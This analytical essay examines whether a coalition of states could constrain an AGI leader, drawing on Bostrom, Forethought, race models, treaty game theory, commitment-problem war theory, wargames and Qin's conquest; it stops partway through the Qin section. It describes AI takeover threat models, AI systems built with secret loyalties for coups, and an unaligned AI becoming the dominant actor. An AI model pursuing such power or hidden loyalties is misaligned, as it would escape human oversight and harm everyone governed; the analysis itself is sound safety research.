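# Whether a Broad Coalition Could Steer the AI Transition Before Any Single Actor Seizes Control

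## What a single actor would need to seize control, and what a coalition would have to do first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do, and more cheaply. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Rulers have always depended on other people to work, fight and administer, and those people could refuse. Once AI does most work, research and defence, rulers depend on people less, and one company, state, small group or AI system might become able to impose its will on everyone else.

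One proposed safeguard is a broad coalition of many independent actors with different interests, who accept joint decisions and none of whom can rule the others. The coalition would have to exist, and have some way to enforce its decisions, before anyone gains the power to ignore it. How much time that leaves depends on what a single actor would need to seize control and how soon others would notice it getting close.

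### Decisive advantage and the singleton

This literature often uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

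Under this definition, a singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) that nobody can thwart. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone finds it in their interest to follow. So a singleton need not be a single actor. A coalition whose joint decisions bind every state might amount to a singleton without any member ruling the rest.

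A single actor could seize control with a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. The term comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises the relevant chapter for an online reading group. People who have the advantage may not use it if doing so would risk their own survival, and Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton.

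The leading project's advantage comes from the gap between it and the next one. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. Whether a lead of that size is harmless depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one L months behind the other, and capability doubles every D months. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. With a four-month lead, the ratio is 1.26 if capability doubles every year, 16 if it doubles every month, and over 100,000 if it doubles every week. The gap also depends on how quickly ideas spread, whether a government regulates or expropriates the winner, and whether AI removes the problem of disloyal staff, which has always limited what a small group can attempt.

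The AI researcher Paul Christiano's dissent, which he contributed to KatjaGrace's post, is still a good statement of the sceptical case. He argued that new technologies usually spread because an inventor gains more by selling than by hoarding, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

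One reader objected that a project need not match half the world economy, since it could target a few armies, or steal. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let it steal other people's. But he allowed that if AI research capacity suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them. Readers also argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers, and some readers took this as proof that the Spanish advantage was never decisive. The rebels' role is worrying for the prospects of a coalition, because the conquerors recruited the people who might have combined against them.

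### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) extends the argument from technology to politics. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published the note as work in progress and describes its recommendations as weakly held.

The argument assumes alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can make AI systems follow the instructions and values they intend. Someone then has to decide what the first AGI obeys. A written constitution will be unclear in places, and someone must have the authority to amend it, so the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say. By default, the board then controls the AGI and the systems the AGI builds.

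An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. If the explosion is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project holds a decisive strategic advantage unless others check it quickly. Forethought lists steps the project might then take, including automating 99% or more of the economy, raising an army very rapidly, disarming other military powers without bloodshed, and blocking rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. The board then decides what happens to the world, even if nobody set out to create a world government. It could hand power back, for instance by publishing the model or giving it to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

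The first step is fairly easy to accept, and if alignment fails the outcome is hardly better for a coalition, because the AI system itself becomes the single actor. The second step needs an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts long enough to reach very high capabilities, and stays concentrated, meaning that it can run without suppliers outside the project. Forethought claims only that present evidence cannot rule out an extreme version of all three conditions together. Concentration looks the most doubtful. Outsiders could withhold chips from a project that must keep buying new ones from abroad, but they would have almost nothing to withhold if the explosion came from better software alone, in data centres that the project already owns.

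A project's chance of seizing control also depends on who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does, and can take it over. A project run by one government has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or cut off components for making chips to force it to share the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which anyone with enough computing power can run). A consortium of governments is the hardest to check because it would have more hard power, could contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer adversaries outside.

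Forethought recommends the consortium, arguing that a world government run by several democracies would be much better than one run by a company or a single state. But a consortium is also the arrangement most likely to become a world government. Bostrom explains why that is worrying. When one state among many turns bad, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies give reformers an example. None of these protections exists in a bad singleton. A broad coalition is therefore a safeguard only if its members can oppose each other, since nobody outside it will be left to do so.

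### Seizing one state first

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to take over its own country, which may not require a lead over the rest of the world. Coups and slides into autocracy have needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and police, and many attempts failed when those people refused. AI systems that can do these jobs remove the need for their cooperation.

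The paper identifies three sources of risk. A head of state or the head of an AI project might deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally, whereas soldiers and civil servants owe loyalty to the law. Someone inside a developer might build a secret loyalty into its AI systems. Ordinary use would not reveal this loyalty, and the systems might pass it on as they take over the work of building their successors. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking. The paper's proposals include rules that forbid AI systems to assist a coup, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and access to top capabilities for several parties that can watch each other.

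This weakens the reassuring part of Forethought's argument. Forethought expects a government to restrain an overly powerful company, which works only if the company's leaders have not captured that government and it would not itself misuse what it took from them. A coalition of states is also vulnerable to a coup in a leading AI state. Such a coup needs an advantage only over that state's own institutions, so it could come well before anyone holds a decisive advantage over the world. The winner would inherit the state's AI projects and armed forces, and the other coalition members would be dealing with a different government from the one that signed the agreement.

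### The timing condition

The requirement on a coalition fits in one line:

t_r + d_f + d_v < t_a

Here t_r is the date at which others recognise the danger, d_f the time they need to form a coalition, d_v the time they need to set up verification and enforcement, and t_a the date at which someone gains a decisive advantage. Verification is how parties check that others keep an agreement. If t_r + d_f + d_v falls after t_a, the coalition may still exist formally, but the leader can disregard it.

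Nobody knows t_a, and recognition could come late. KatjaGrace's summary gives two reasons from Bostrom. Authorities can probably monitor very large projects, but a small one designed to be secret would be hard to trace. Officials may also miss what is going on if firms and academics resist the idea that their research is dangerous.

Political will also tends to form late. Bostrom expected support for a singleton to grow as unsolved coordination problems became more visible, perhaps after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, each grew out of a world war. States that survive a war can still build institutions afterwards, but they could not do so after another actor had gained a decisive advantage.

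Waiting therefore shortens d_f, as evidence accumulates and reluctant governments become willing, but it also delays the start. A month's delay helps only if it cuts more than a month from the steps that follow. As a made-up example, suppose negotiation takes 36 months if governments start now. If they wait a year, until some frightening incident, it takes 18 months and they finish at month 30, six months earlier. If they wait a second year and negotiation then takes 12 months, they finish at month 36 and have lost the gain. This example assumes that t_a falls after month 30, which governments cannot check.

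Fear does less to shorten d_v, because methods for checking what runs in a data centre take time to design and install. The technical work on verification is therefore worth starting before there is any political agreement to verify. It does not need the same willingness as an agreement, and starting early removes a delay that would otherwise come at the worst moment.

t_a is not fixed either. Countries that control parts of the chip supply can delay it by withholding them, while a leader who sees a coalition forming may hurry and bring it forward. Forethought warns that states outside a leading project may steal the weights, cut corners on safety or launch military strikes if they expect to lose their sovereignty. Partly for this reason, it wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible assurances. But a leader that grows stronger every month may be unable to make its assurances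 credible, which is the commitment problem.

### How broad a coalition should be

The first argument for a broad coalition is that if one member government becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Forethought adds that governments have a better claim than companies to political power, so a project shared by many governments would be more legitimate. It also argues that more people ought to have a stake in something that may end up governing them. A wider membership also brings in more moral views, which matters a great deal if early decisions are hard to reverse. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton permanently stable.

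But each new member is another government that has to agree, so d_f grows. Each is also another place from which the technology can leak. One of KatjaGrace's readers paraphrased Bostrom as saying that a country that leaves a shared nuclear project must build its own reactors and acquire fissile material, while one that leaves a shared AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives. The widest coalition may also never form, because global democratic control would require the United States to give up a lot of power. Forethought fears that pressing for such control would make the United States more likely to go alone. Its note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

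Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies. It calculates that going from a single person in charge to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds about one more, so the first step matters far more for moral diversity.

The arithmetic is roughly right, though going from a hundred million people to eight billion is a factor of 80, which is closer to two orders of magnitude. The problem is the scale, because counting in orders of magnitude assumes that value rises with the logarithm of the number of people represented. If each additional person counted equally, the move to a hundred million would add 0.1 billion people and the move to eight billion would add another 7.9 billion, so the second move would rank higher. The logarithm is a reasonable guess for diversity, because the second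 hundred million people mostly hold views already present in the first, but that depends on where the first hundred million live.

A second note offers a sharper test, because it contains an explicit model of what breadth is good for. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people value a little for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, and that nobody values enough to pay for alone. If everyone agrees to pay, each person's dollar brings in everybody else's, so the gain from the bargain grows with the number of people in it. The model gives each person this utility function:

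u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is spending on one's own basic needs, y is spending on private projects that nobody else cares about, and g is total spending on the shared good. A dollar spent on private projects is worth five billion times as much to its owner as a dollar spent on the shared good. The table shows how $100 trillion gets spent under different distributions. The row for a hundred million people applies the same formula to the coalition of democracies; the other rows are from Forethought.

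| Who holds the money | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly all | $0 |
| 100 million people who coordinate | $40 billion | nearly all | $0 |
| 10 billion people who do not coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With these values, a hundred million people fund the shared good no better than a dictator does, and the whole gain comes from adding the rest of humanity, which the first note treats as a minor step. The ratio of five billion was chosen for illustration, though. Forethought tentatively finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion only somewhat plausible. At a ratio of a million, a coalition of a hundred million already moves its spare wealth to the shared good, and adding the rest of humanity changes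 little. So the claim about a hundred million people is probably right about gains from trade, but there is a real chance that it is badly wrong.

Coordination matters more than either number. In an appendix Forethought lets both kinds of spending bring diminishing returns, with the utility function xᵃ + kgᵇ, where a and b lie between 0 and 1. A single ruler with total wealth B chooses g so that

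a(B − g)ᵃ⁻¹ = kbgᵇ⁻¹

The left side is the incentive to spend privately, and the right side is the incentive to spend on the shared good. Dividing the same wealth among N people who do not coordinate multiplies the left side by N¹⁻ᵃ, because N people's private wants take more spending to satisfy than one person's. Shared spending then falls below the dictator's level. If the N people do coordinate, the multiplier becomes N⁻ᵃ, and shared spending rises above that level. But a dictator can still fund more of the shared good than a coordinated group, for example if people care about private goods only up to a fixed amount but always buy those first. The dictator then has only one person's wants to satisfy before funding the shared good.

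In the same note, Forethought is pessimistic about coordination by consent. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails when one party refuses. A contract that needs 90% of signatures tempts each party to let the others contribute. Forethought concludes that a government with the power to tax is, for now, the best available method. So the stalemate that critics of broad coalitions predict is a real weakness in the argument from gains from trade. That argument works for a body that can compel contributions, but it may not work for an alliance that any member can block. The next question is whether members can make an agreement self-enforcing, so that none gains by leaving.

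Headcount also leaves out the number of separate governments, which matters in a coup. A hundred million people spread over five governments have five sets of institutions between them and a dictator, rather than the one they would have under a single government. For protection against a seizure of power, the number of governments is probably more important than the number of people.

### How close the race stands

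Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on Epoch's count. At the top of the table in June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with error ranges that overlap almost completely.

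These figures somewhat overstate the turnover because they count models rather than companies. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, o1 took the lead from another OpenAI model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March 2025, but o3 retook the lead for OpenAI 16 days later.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the closed frontier. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed it by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, however, and at that rate an 8-point gap would be about seven months rather than four.

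The lead between countries matters more for the world-government argument than the lead between companies. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The lead passed only between companies that the US government could regulate or take over. If it did, their seven-week leads over each other would disappear, leaving the seven-month lead over China.

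A seven-month lead would produce Christiano's 10,000-fold jump, a little over 13 doublings, only if capability doubled about every 16 days. A project that started with a hundred times the budget he assumed would need only a 100-fold jump, so capability would have to double about once a month. With a seven-week lead, it would have to double about every four days in the first case and every week in the second. These calculations crudely treat capability as if it were productivity, but they suggest that present leads become decisive only if progress speeds up enormously. A coalition's deadline therefore depends largely on whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

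The pace at which a developer's new models improve is a better guide to how much AI is speeding up its research than the share of the work it hands to AI systems. That share would be a poor guide because handing over more tasks may bring results only slightly sooner if experiments have to wait for computing power.

Progress on the Epoch AI index sped up with the first reasoning models in September 2024, to 14 points a year against 6 for non-reasoning models, but the frontier has since risen in a straight line. Self-acceleration strong enough to matter here should eventually bend that line upwards, though the change might take some months to appear because public models reflect earlier research. The index also depends largely on models that outsiders can test. If a developer kept its best system back to do research, it would build a lead that the public scores did not show, and other governments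 would recognise the danger later.

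## Models and wargames of races and coalitions

Developers in a close race have a reason to skimp on safety, because a rival may get ahead while they take precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this incentive. One of its results concerns merging teams, which is about the simplest form of coalition.

### Racing and merging

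In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by lowering its level of safety.

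A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by deviating alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the cut brings in εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

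s = μ/(en)

and if μ is larger than en, every team chooses complete safety. Below that limit, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the precautions.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is. If every team's capability is public, the leader considers only the runner-up. It sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by taking risks to overtake it. The table shows the probability of disaster these formulas give for races with μ = 2.

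| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Having fewer teams nearly always lowers it too, with an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. When the importance of skill (μ) is 4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

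Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that races in their model are safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This is awkward for a coalition, because verification usually means finding out how capable the members are. But the equilibrium describes teams that have made no agreements. Teams that coordinate could avoid it, and secrecy makes it harder to build the trust they need to do so. The no-information case is probably out of reach now anyway. In 2013 nobody knew how hard AI was to build, so teams were in effect ignorant of their own capability. Developers that now test every new model on public benchmarks know roughly how capable they are relative to others.

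Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. If five teams with public capabilities and full enmity merge into two, the risk in the table falls from 67% to 42%. A joint project may also reduce enmity. If all the teams merge, the remaining team has no reason to cut its precautions because it has no rival to beat.

That last team might be a single actor, though. The model counts a working AI as a success whoever owns it, and fear of living under another team's AI enters only through e. The model also draws a merged team's capability at random, like any other team's, so it leaves out the effect of pooling. When capabilities are public, pooling could matter more than the number of teams. If the leader and the runner-up pool their work, their lead over everyone else probably grows, and the merged team can take more precautions.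 If the runner-up merges with the third-place team and nearly catches the leader, the lead Δ shrinks and the leader cuts its precautions. A coalition of laggards could therefore make the race more dangerous, unless the leader joins it or agrees to slow down.

### Why large agreements tend to achieve little

States are unlikely to merge their AI projects completely, but they can sign agreements. No higher authority can make them comply, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing: no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study such agreements. In one, the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on each other. In the other, countries interact repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only with punishments they would still be willing to carry out after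 the defection. In both models, when many countries shared an environmental resource, agreements achieved little more than no cooperation at all. Large agreements were usually possible only when there was little to gain from cooperating.

In a simplified example, twenty states can each contribute 1 unit to something that benefits them all. Each contribution gives every state b units, including states that contribute nothing. If b is below 1, no state contributes on its own. A coalition of k states gains kb units in total from each contribution, so its members contribute if kb is at least 1.

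With b = 0.3, the smallest coalition that passes this test has four members. Each contributes 1 and receives 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2. All four stay because if one left, the other three would each get back only 0.9 for contributing 1 and would stop, so the leaver would lose its 0.2.

Suppose a fifth state joins. Each member then gains 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5, which is better for everybody. But if the fifth member leaves, the other four will keep contributing because they still gain by doing so, and it will receive 1.2 without contributing. It therefore leaves, as would a sixth or a twentieth member.

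With b = 0.06, the coalition needs 17 members before contributing pays, and by the same reasoning it stays at 17.

| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable coalition | 4 | 17 |
| Gain to each member | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Gain to each outsider | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| Gain to each state if all 20 contribute | 5 | 0.2 |
| Share of the possible total gain | 20% | 85% |

The stable coalition size is roughly 1/b, so it shrinks as cooperation becomes more valuable. A treaty that nearly every government has signed may require only actions that make little difference.

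This example fits safety research that anyone can use fairly well, but a pause in dangerous development less well, because an outsider benefits from the lower risk and also gets ahead while the members hold back. States would therefore have a stronger incentive to stay outside than the table shows. The example also treats the twenty states as equals, whereas an AI agreement might need only the few that can build the most capable systems, so a coalition of four could be enough if it included those states.

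### Penalties, exclusion and indispensable members

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for a way to prevent free-riding on climate policy. He found that without sanctions, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable, but that small trade penalties on non-participants could hold a large coalition together.

The same thing happens in the example with b = 0.3. A state that joins gives up 1 and gets back 0.3 from its own contribution, so it joins if it would lose more than 0.7 by staying outside. If each member imposes a penalty of 0.06 on every outsider, four members impose a total of 0.24 on each, which is too little to make anyone join. Twelve members impose 0.72, so every remaining outsider does better by joining. Once all twenty states are in, a state that left would face penalties of 1.14, so none leaves.

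A club's penalties therefore work only if it has enough members, or a few whose markets outsiders cannot do without. In the example, penalties also cost members nothing, while real trade restrictions cost both sides. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members may find the penalties too expensive to impose, and outsiders may regard them as bullying.

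Reserving some of the benefits for members is gentler, and it works best where there is most to gain. If all twenty states contribute at b = 0.3, each gets 5, and a state that left would get 5.7 if it still received all the benefits. Withholding a little over 12% of the benefits is enough to make leaving unattractive. At b = 0.06, a member gets 0.2 and a leaver would get 1.14, so the coalition would have to withhold more than 82%. This reverses the earlier pattern, in which the more valuable agreement was harder to hold together.

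However, holding a full coalition together is easier than building one. At b = 0.3, withholding 15% of the benefits would keep all twenty states in, but a group of four would not attract a fifth member. If the group withholds half, it starts to grow on its own once it has five members.

An AI coalition could reserve access to models, chips and revenue for its members, but nonmembers would also benefit if it lowered the risk of catastrophe or global dictatorship. The benefits reserved for members would therefore have to be large enough to outweigh the burden of providing that protection to everyone.

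Free-riding also disappears if the benefits appear only when all twenty states contribute. At b = 0.3, a state that leaves gets nothing instead of 5, so nobody leaves. But it is equally stable for nobody to contribute, because a state that contributes while others hold back loses what it put in. Each state can also threaten to leave unless it gets a larger share, and one hostile government can deny everyone the benefits.

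To be indispensable, a state has to supply something the others cannot replace, such as an essential part of the machinery for making chips, and it stays indispensable only until they learn to make it themselves. A treaty cannot make a member indispensable just by declaring that the coalition will end if that member leaves. If the nineteen remaining states could carry on and keep 4.7 each, few would believe their threat to give up.

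### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

These calculations assume that members stay as strong as they were when they signed. If one member is growing much stronger, the commitment problem returns, because that state may later have no reason to keep its promises. Political scientists have mostly studied this problem as a cause of war.

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division without a fight would leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might still fail to agree on one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or they may be unable to commit to a deal that both prefer to war.

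*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a convenient model of shifting power. In every period, two states divide something worth 1. War settles the division for good and destroys a fraction d of the value. The rising state would win a war now with probability p, and a war in any later period with probability p + Δ.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) in each period. If it waits, the rising state can demand (p + Δ)(1 − d) from the next period onwards, because that is what it could then get by fighting. The declining state keeps 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). The rising state could offer it everything in the first period as compensation, but to a patient state one period counts for little. A patient declining state therefore prefers to fight now if

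Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose war destroys 20% of the value and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 40% to 80%. If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in each period. If it waits, it ends up with 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The rising state expects only 0.32 from a war now, so both sides would prefer a permanent half-and-half split. But the declining state knows in advance that the rising state can demand 0.64 once it is stronger.

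The size of the shift needed to start a war depends heavily on how destructive the war would be. If war destroys 10% of the value, a shift of more than 11 percentage points is enough. At 20%, the shift must exceed 25 points, and at 50% or more no shift is large enough. This is mildly reassuring about open war between nuclear powers but much less so about sabotage, because a small shift is enough to prompt an attack that delays a rival's project and destroys little.

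Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could secure by force. If power shifts more slowly, the rising state has several chances to compensate the declining state while the balance is still close.

A period here is roughly the time it takes to make a new offer and deliver on it. If AI capabilities rise sharply within six months and a treaty takes three years to negotiate, the whole rise happens within one period. However, *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that models shifts in power over any number of periods, concludes that relatively slow shifts may also cause preventive war.

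Fearon's own condition is easier to meet:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight it gives the next period compared with the present one. For a patient state δ is close to 1, so the right side is close to zero and almost any lasting shift in power satisfies the condition. The results differ because a state bears the cost of war once in Fearon's model and for ever in Powell's. A war over AI that mainly wrecked data centres might be closer to Fearon's case, since the loser's rivals could rebuild them.

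In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

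*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence. It argues that both, especially the commitment problem, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Whether the formal condition holds depends on Δ, the size of the shift in power, which nobody can measure in advance. But a government may act on its own estimate of Δ, and talk of permanent dominance gives it a reason to estimate high.

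Fearon also mentions a remedy, which is for the rising state to transfer some of the sources of its new strength. It has an incentive to do so if it would otherwise be attacked. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains. An AI leader could similarly share chips or model weights.

Powell discusses bargaining over territory that is itself a source of military power. Small concessions can keep the peace if each changes the odds of victory only slightly, but a concession that changes them abruptly, such as control of a mountain pass, can lead to war. With AI, a government can easily share access to computing power a little at a time and cut it off if the other side breaks the deal. Model weights are more like the mountain pass, because a state either has a working copy or does not, and nobody can take the copy back.

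A coalition could also act as the guarantor that these two-state models lack. The timing condition applies here too, because the coalition would have to be able to punish the rising state after the shift as well as before it. Otherwise, its guarantee would not reassure a government worried about what the rising state will do later.

### What players did in 43 games

Wargames let people face these incentives without a formal model of how they will respond. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that three of the four authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

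Players usually form four teams, representing the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. In it, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research capacity, and it can keep either choice secret. All teams commit before they learn what the others have done, and the facilitator works out the consequences, often with dice. Research moves the teams along a technology tree towards "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI. A team that deploys it rolls dice to see whether it is safe.

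The facilitators did not count how often players cooperated. They describe only a few games in which players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and defections were common even in those. Under an optional rule, the facilitator privately asked each party to such a treaty whether it would comply. Defecting was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity defected.

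Many games reached negotiations near the end, but under time pressure these usually failed to satisfy both states. In almost all games, the facilitator offered a team that was about to deploy its most advanced AI the option to wait for safety reasons. No team took it, although many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. Players were evidently more willing to stop earlier. Some groups paused development before anyone had built such a system, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often prevented a catastrophe.

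Where cooperation worked, governments had usually imposed it on their companies by nationalising them or through public–private partnerships. Players found this easier in China than in the United States. The facilitators saw the best prospects where players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time, and then agreed on treaties with strong verification. They also came to think that an agreement often had to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Without that guarantee, the state that was behind had reason to attack before its rival deployed.

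In quite a few games the runner-up did attack. Some conflicts broke out even though the leader had worked hard on safety, because the other side feared a rival's values would become permanent. This is close to the commitment problem Fearon describes, since those players were afraid of the peace that would follow. They were probably not calculating shifts in power, so the resemblance is some evidence that the problem does not depend on perfectly rational states.

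Armstrong and colleagues' race model assumes a single winner, but in the games several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and one failure was enough to spoil the outcome. If two systems are each 80% likely to be safe, there is only a 64% chance that both are. When rivals are close behind, the leader's caution is therefore not enough, and an agreement has to cover those rivals too.

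Two other patterns in the games matter for a coalition's chances of holding a leader back. Players stole model weights or research secrets in all or nearly all games, which could suddenly erase a lead or the value of withholding technology. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and increased mistrust between the teams. In roughly a third of the more recent games, competition for chips was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan.

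These games are weak evidence about how often real governments would cooperate. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the results of players' actions and interpreted what happened. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the analysis rests on their memory. They also built some of the findings into the rules. They set the game up so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, which made it likely that governments would fall behind.

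The results could be biased toward or against cooperation. The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and most groups knew more about AI than the general population. They may cooperate more readily than real politicians, who have voters and generals to satisfy. But players also knew that the game would soon end, and betraying a partner on the last turn has no later consequences. A real leader could expect to escape consequences only if its advantage were decisive. Findings about particular governments deserve even less weight. For example, the facilitators saw China act more consistently than the United States, but the people playing China were mostly Westerners.

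The games also had few roles for anyone outside the two leading AI countries. The facilitators had tried other teams in early free-form versions, and found that actors with no advanced AI research and no power to govern it had few options and seldom changed the outcome. Most countries may in fact have little influence on an AI race, but the result may also reflect how the facilitators judged those teams' actions, because a country that makes an essential part of the chip supply can affect the game only if the rules let it refuse to sell.

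## Qin's conquest of China and the coalitions against Napoleon

Real states have faced rising powers many times, with far more at stake than players in a game. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will combine against any state that threatens to dominate them. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, the theory's leading proponent, who held that others oppose a state or coalition that accumulates too much power. If this tendency is general, a coalition against an AI leader should form without anyone designing it.

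Modern Europe is the theory's main evidence, because nobody has conquered all of it. Ancient China is harder to reconcile with the theory. It was also a system of independent states that fought wars and made alliances, but one of them, Qin, finished conquering the rest in 221 BC. In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2005) asks why such similar systems ended so differently.

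### How Qin split its rivals

Chinese states had balanced against each other for centuries before Qin's rise. In 656 BC an alliance led by Qi stopped the southern state of Chu, and in the mid-fourth century Qi intervened twice to defeat Wei. So their failure to stop Qin needs a more specific explanation.

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, an article that preceded the book, Hui starts with the reforms that Qin introduced from 356 BC. Qin appointed officials on merit, extended its administration down to individual households, taxed almost everything above subsistence and introduced universal conscription. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before the reforms, and 51 of the 95 afterwards.

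Six other large states stood in Qin's way. Their diplomats proposed a "vertical" alliance (*hezong*), so called because the six lay roughly in a north–south line to the east of Qin. Qin answered with "horizontal" deals (*lianheng*), which tied individual states to it from east to west. Other states responded as allies to only eight of Qin's 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances, and the three that beat it did too little damage to stop its rise.

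Free riding accounts for some of this, but the six states also wanted each other's land. They attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded while they were fighting each other. Qin also wasn't the obvious danger at first, because Qi was the strongest state from 341 BC until Qin caught up in 288. Qin then turned the alliance-builders against Qi, and in 284 they crushed the state best placed to resist Qin.

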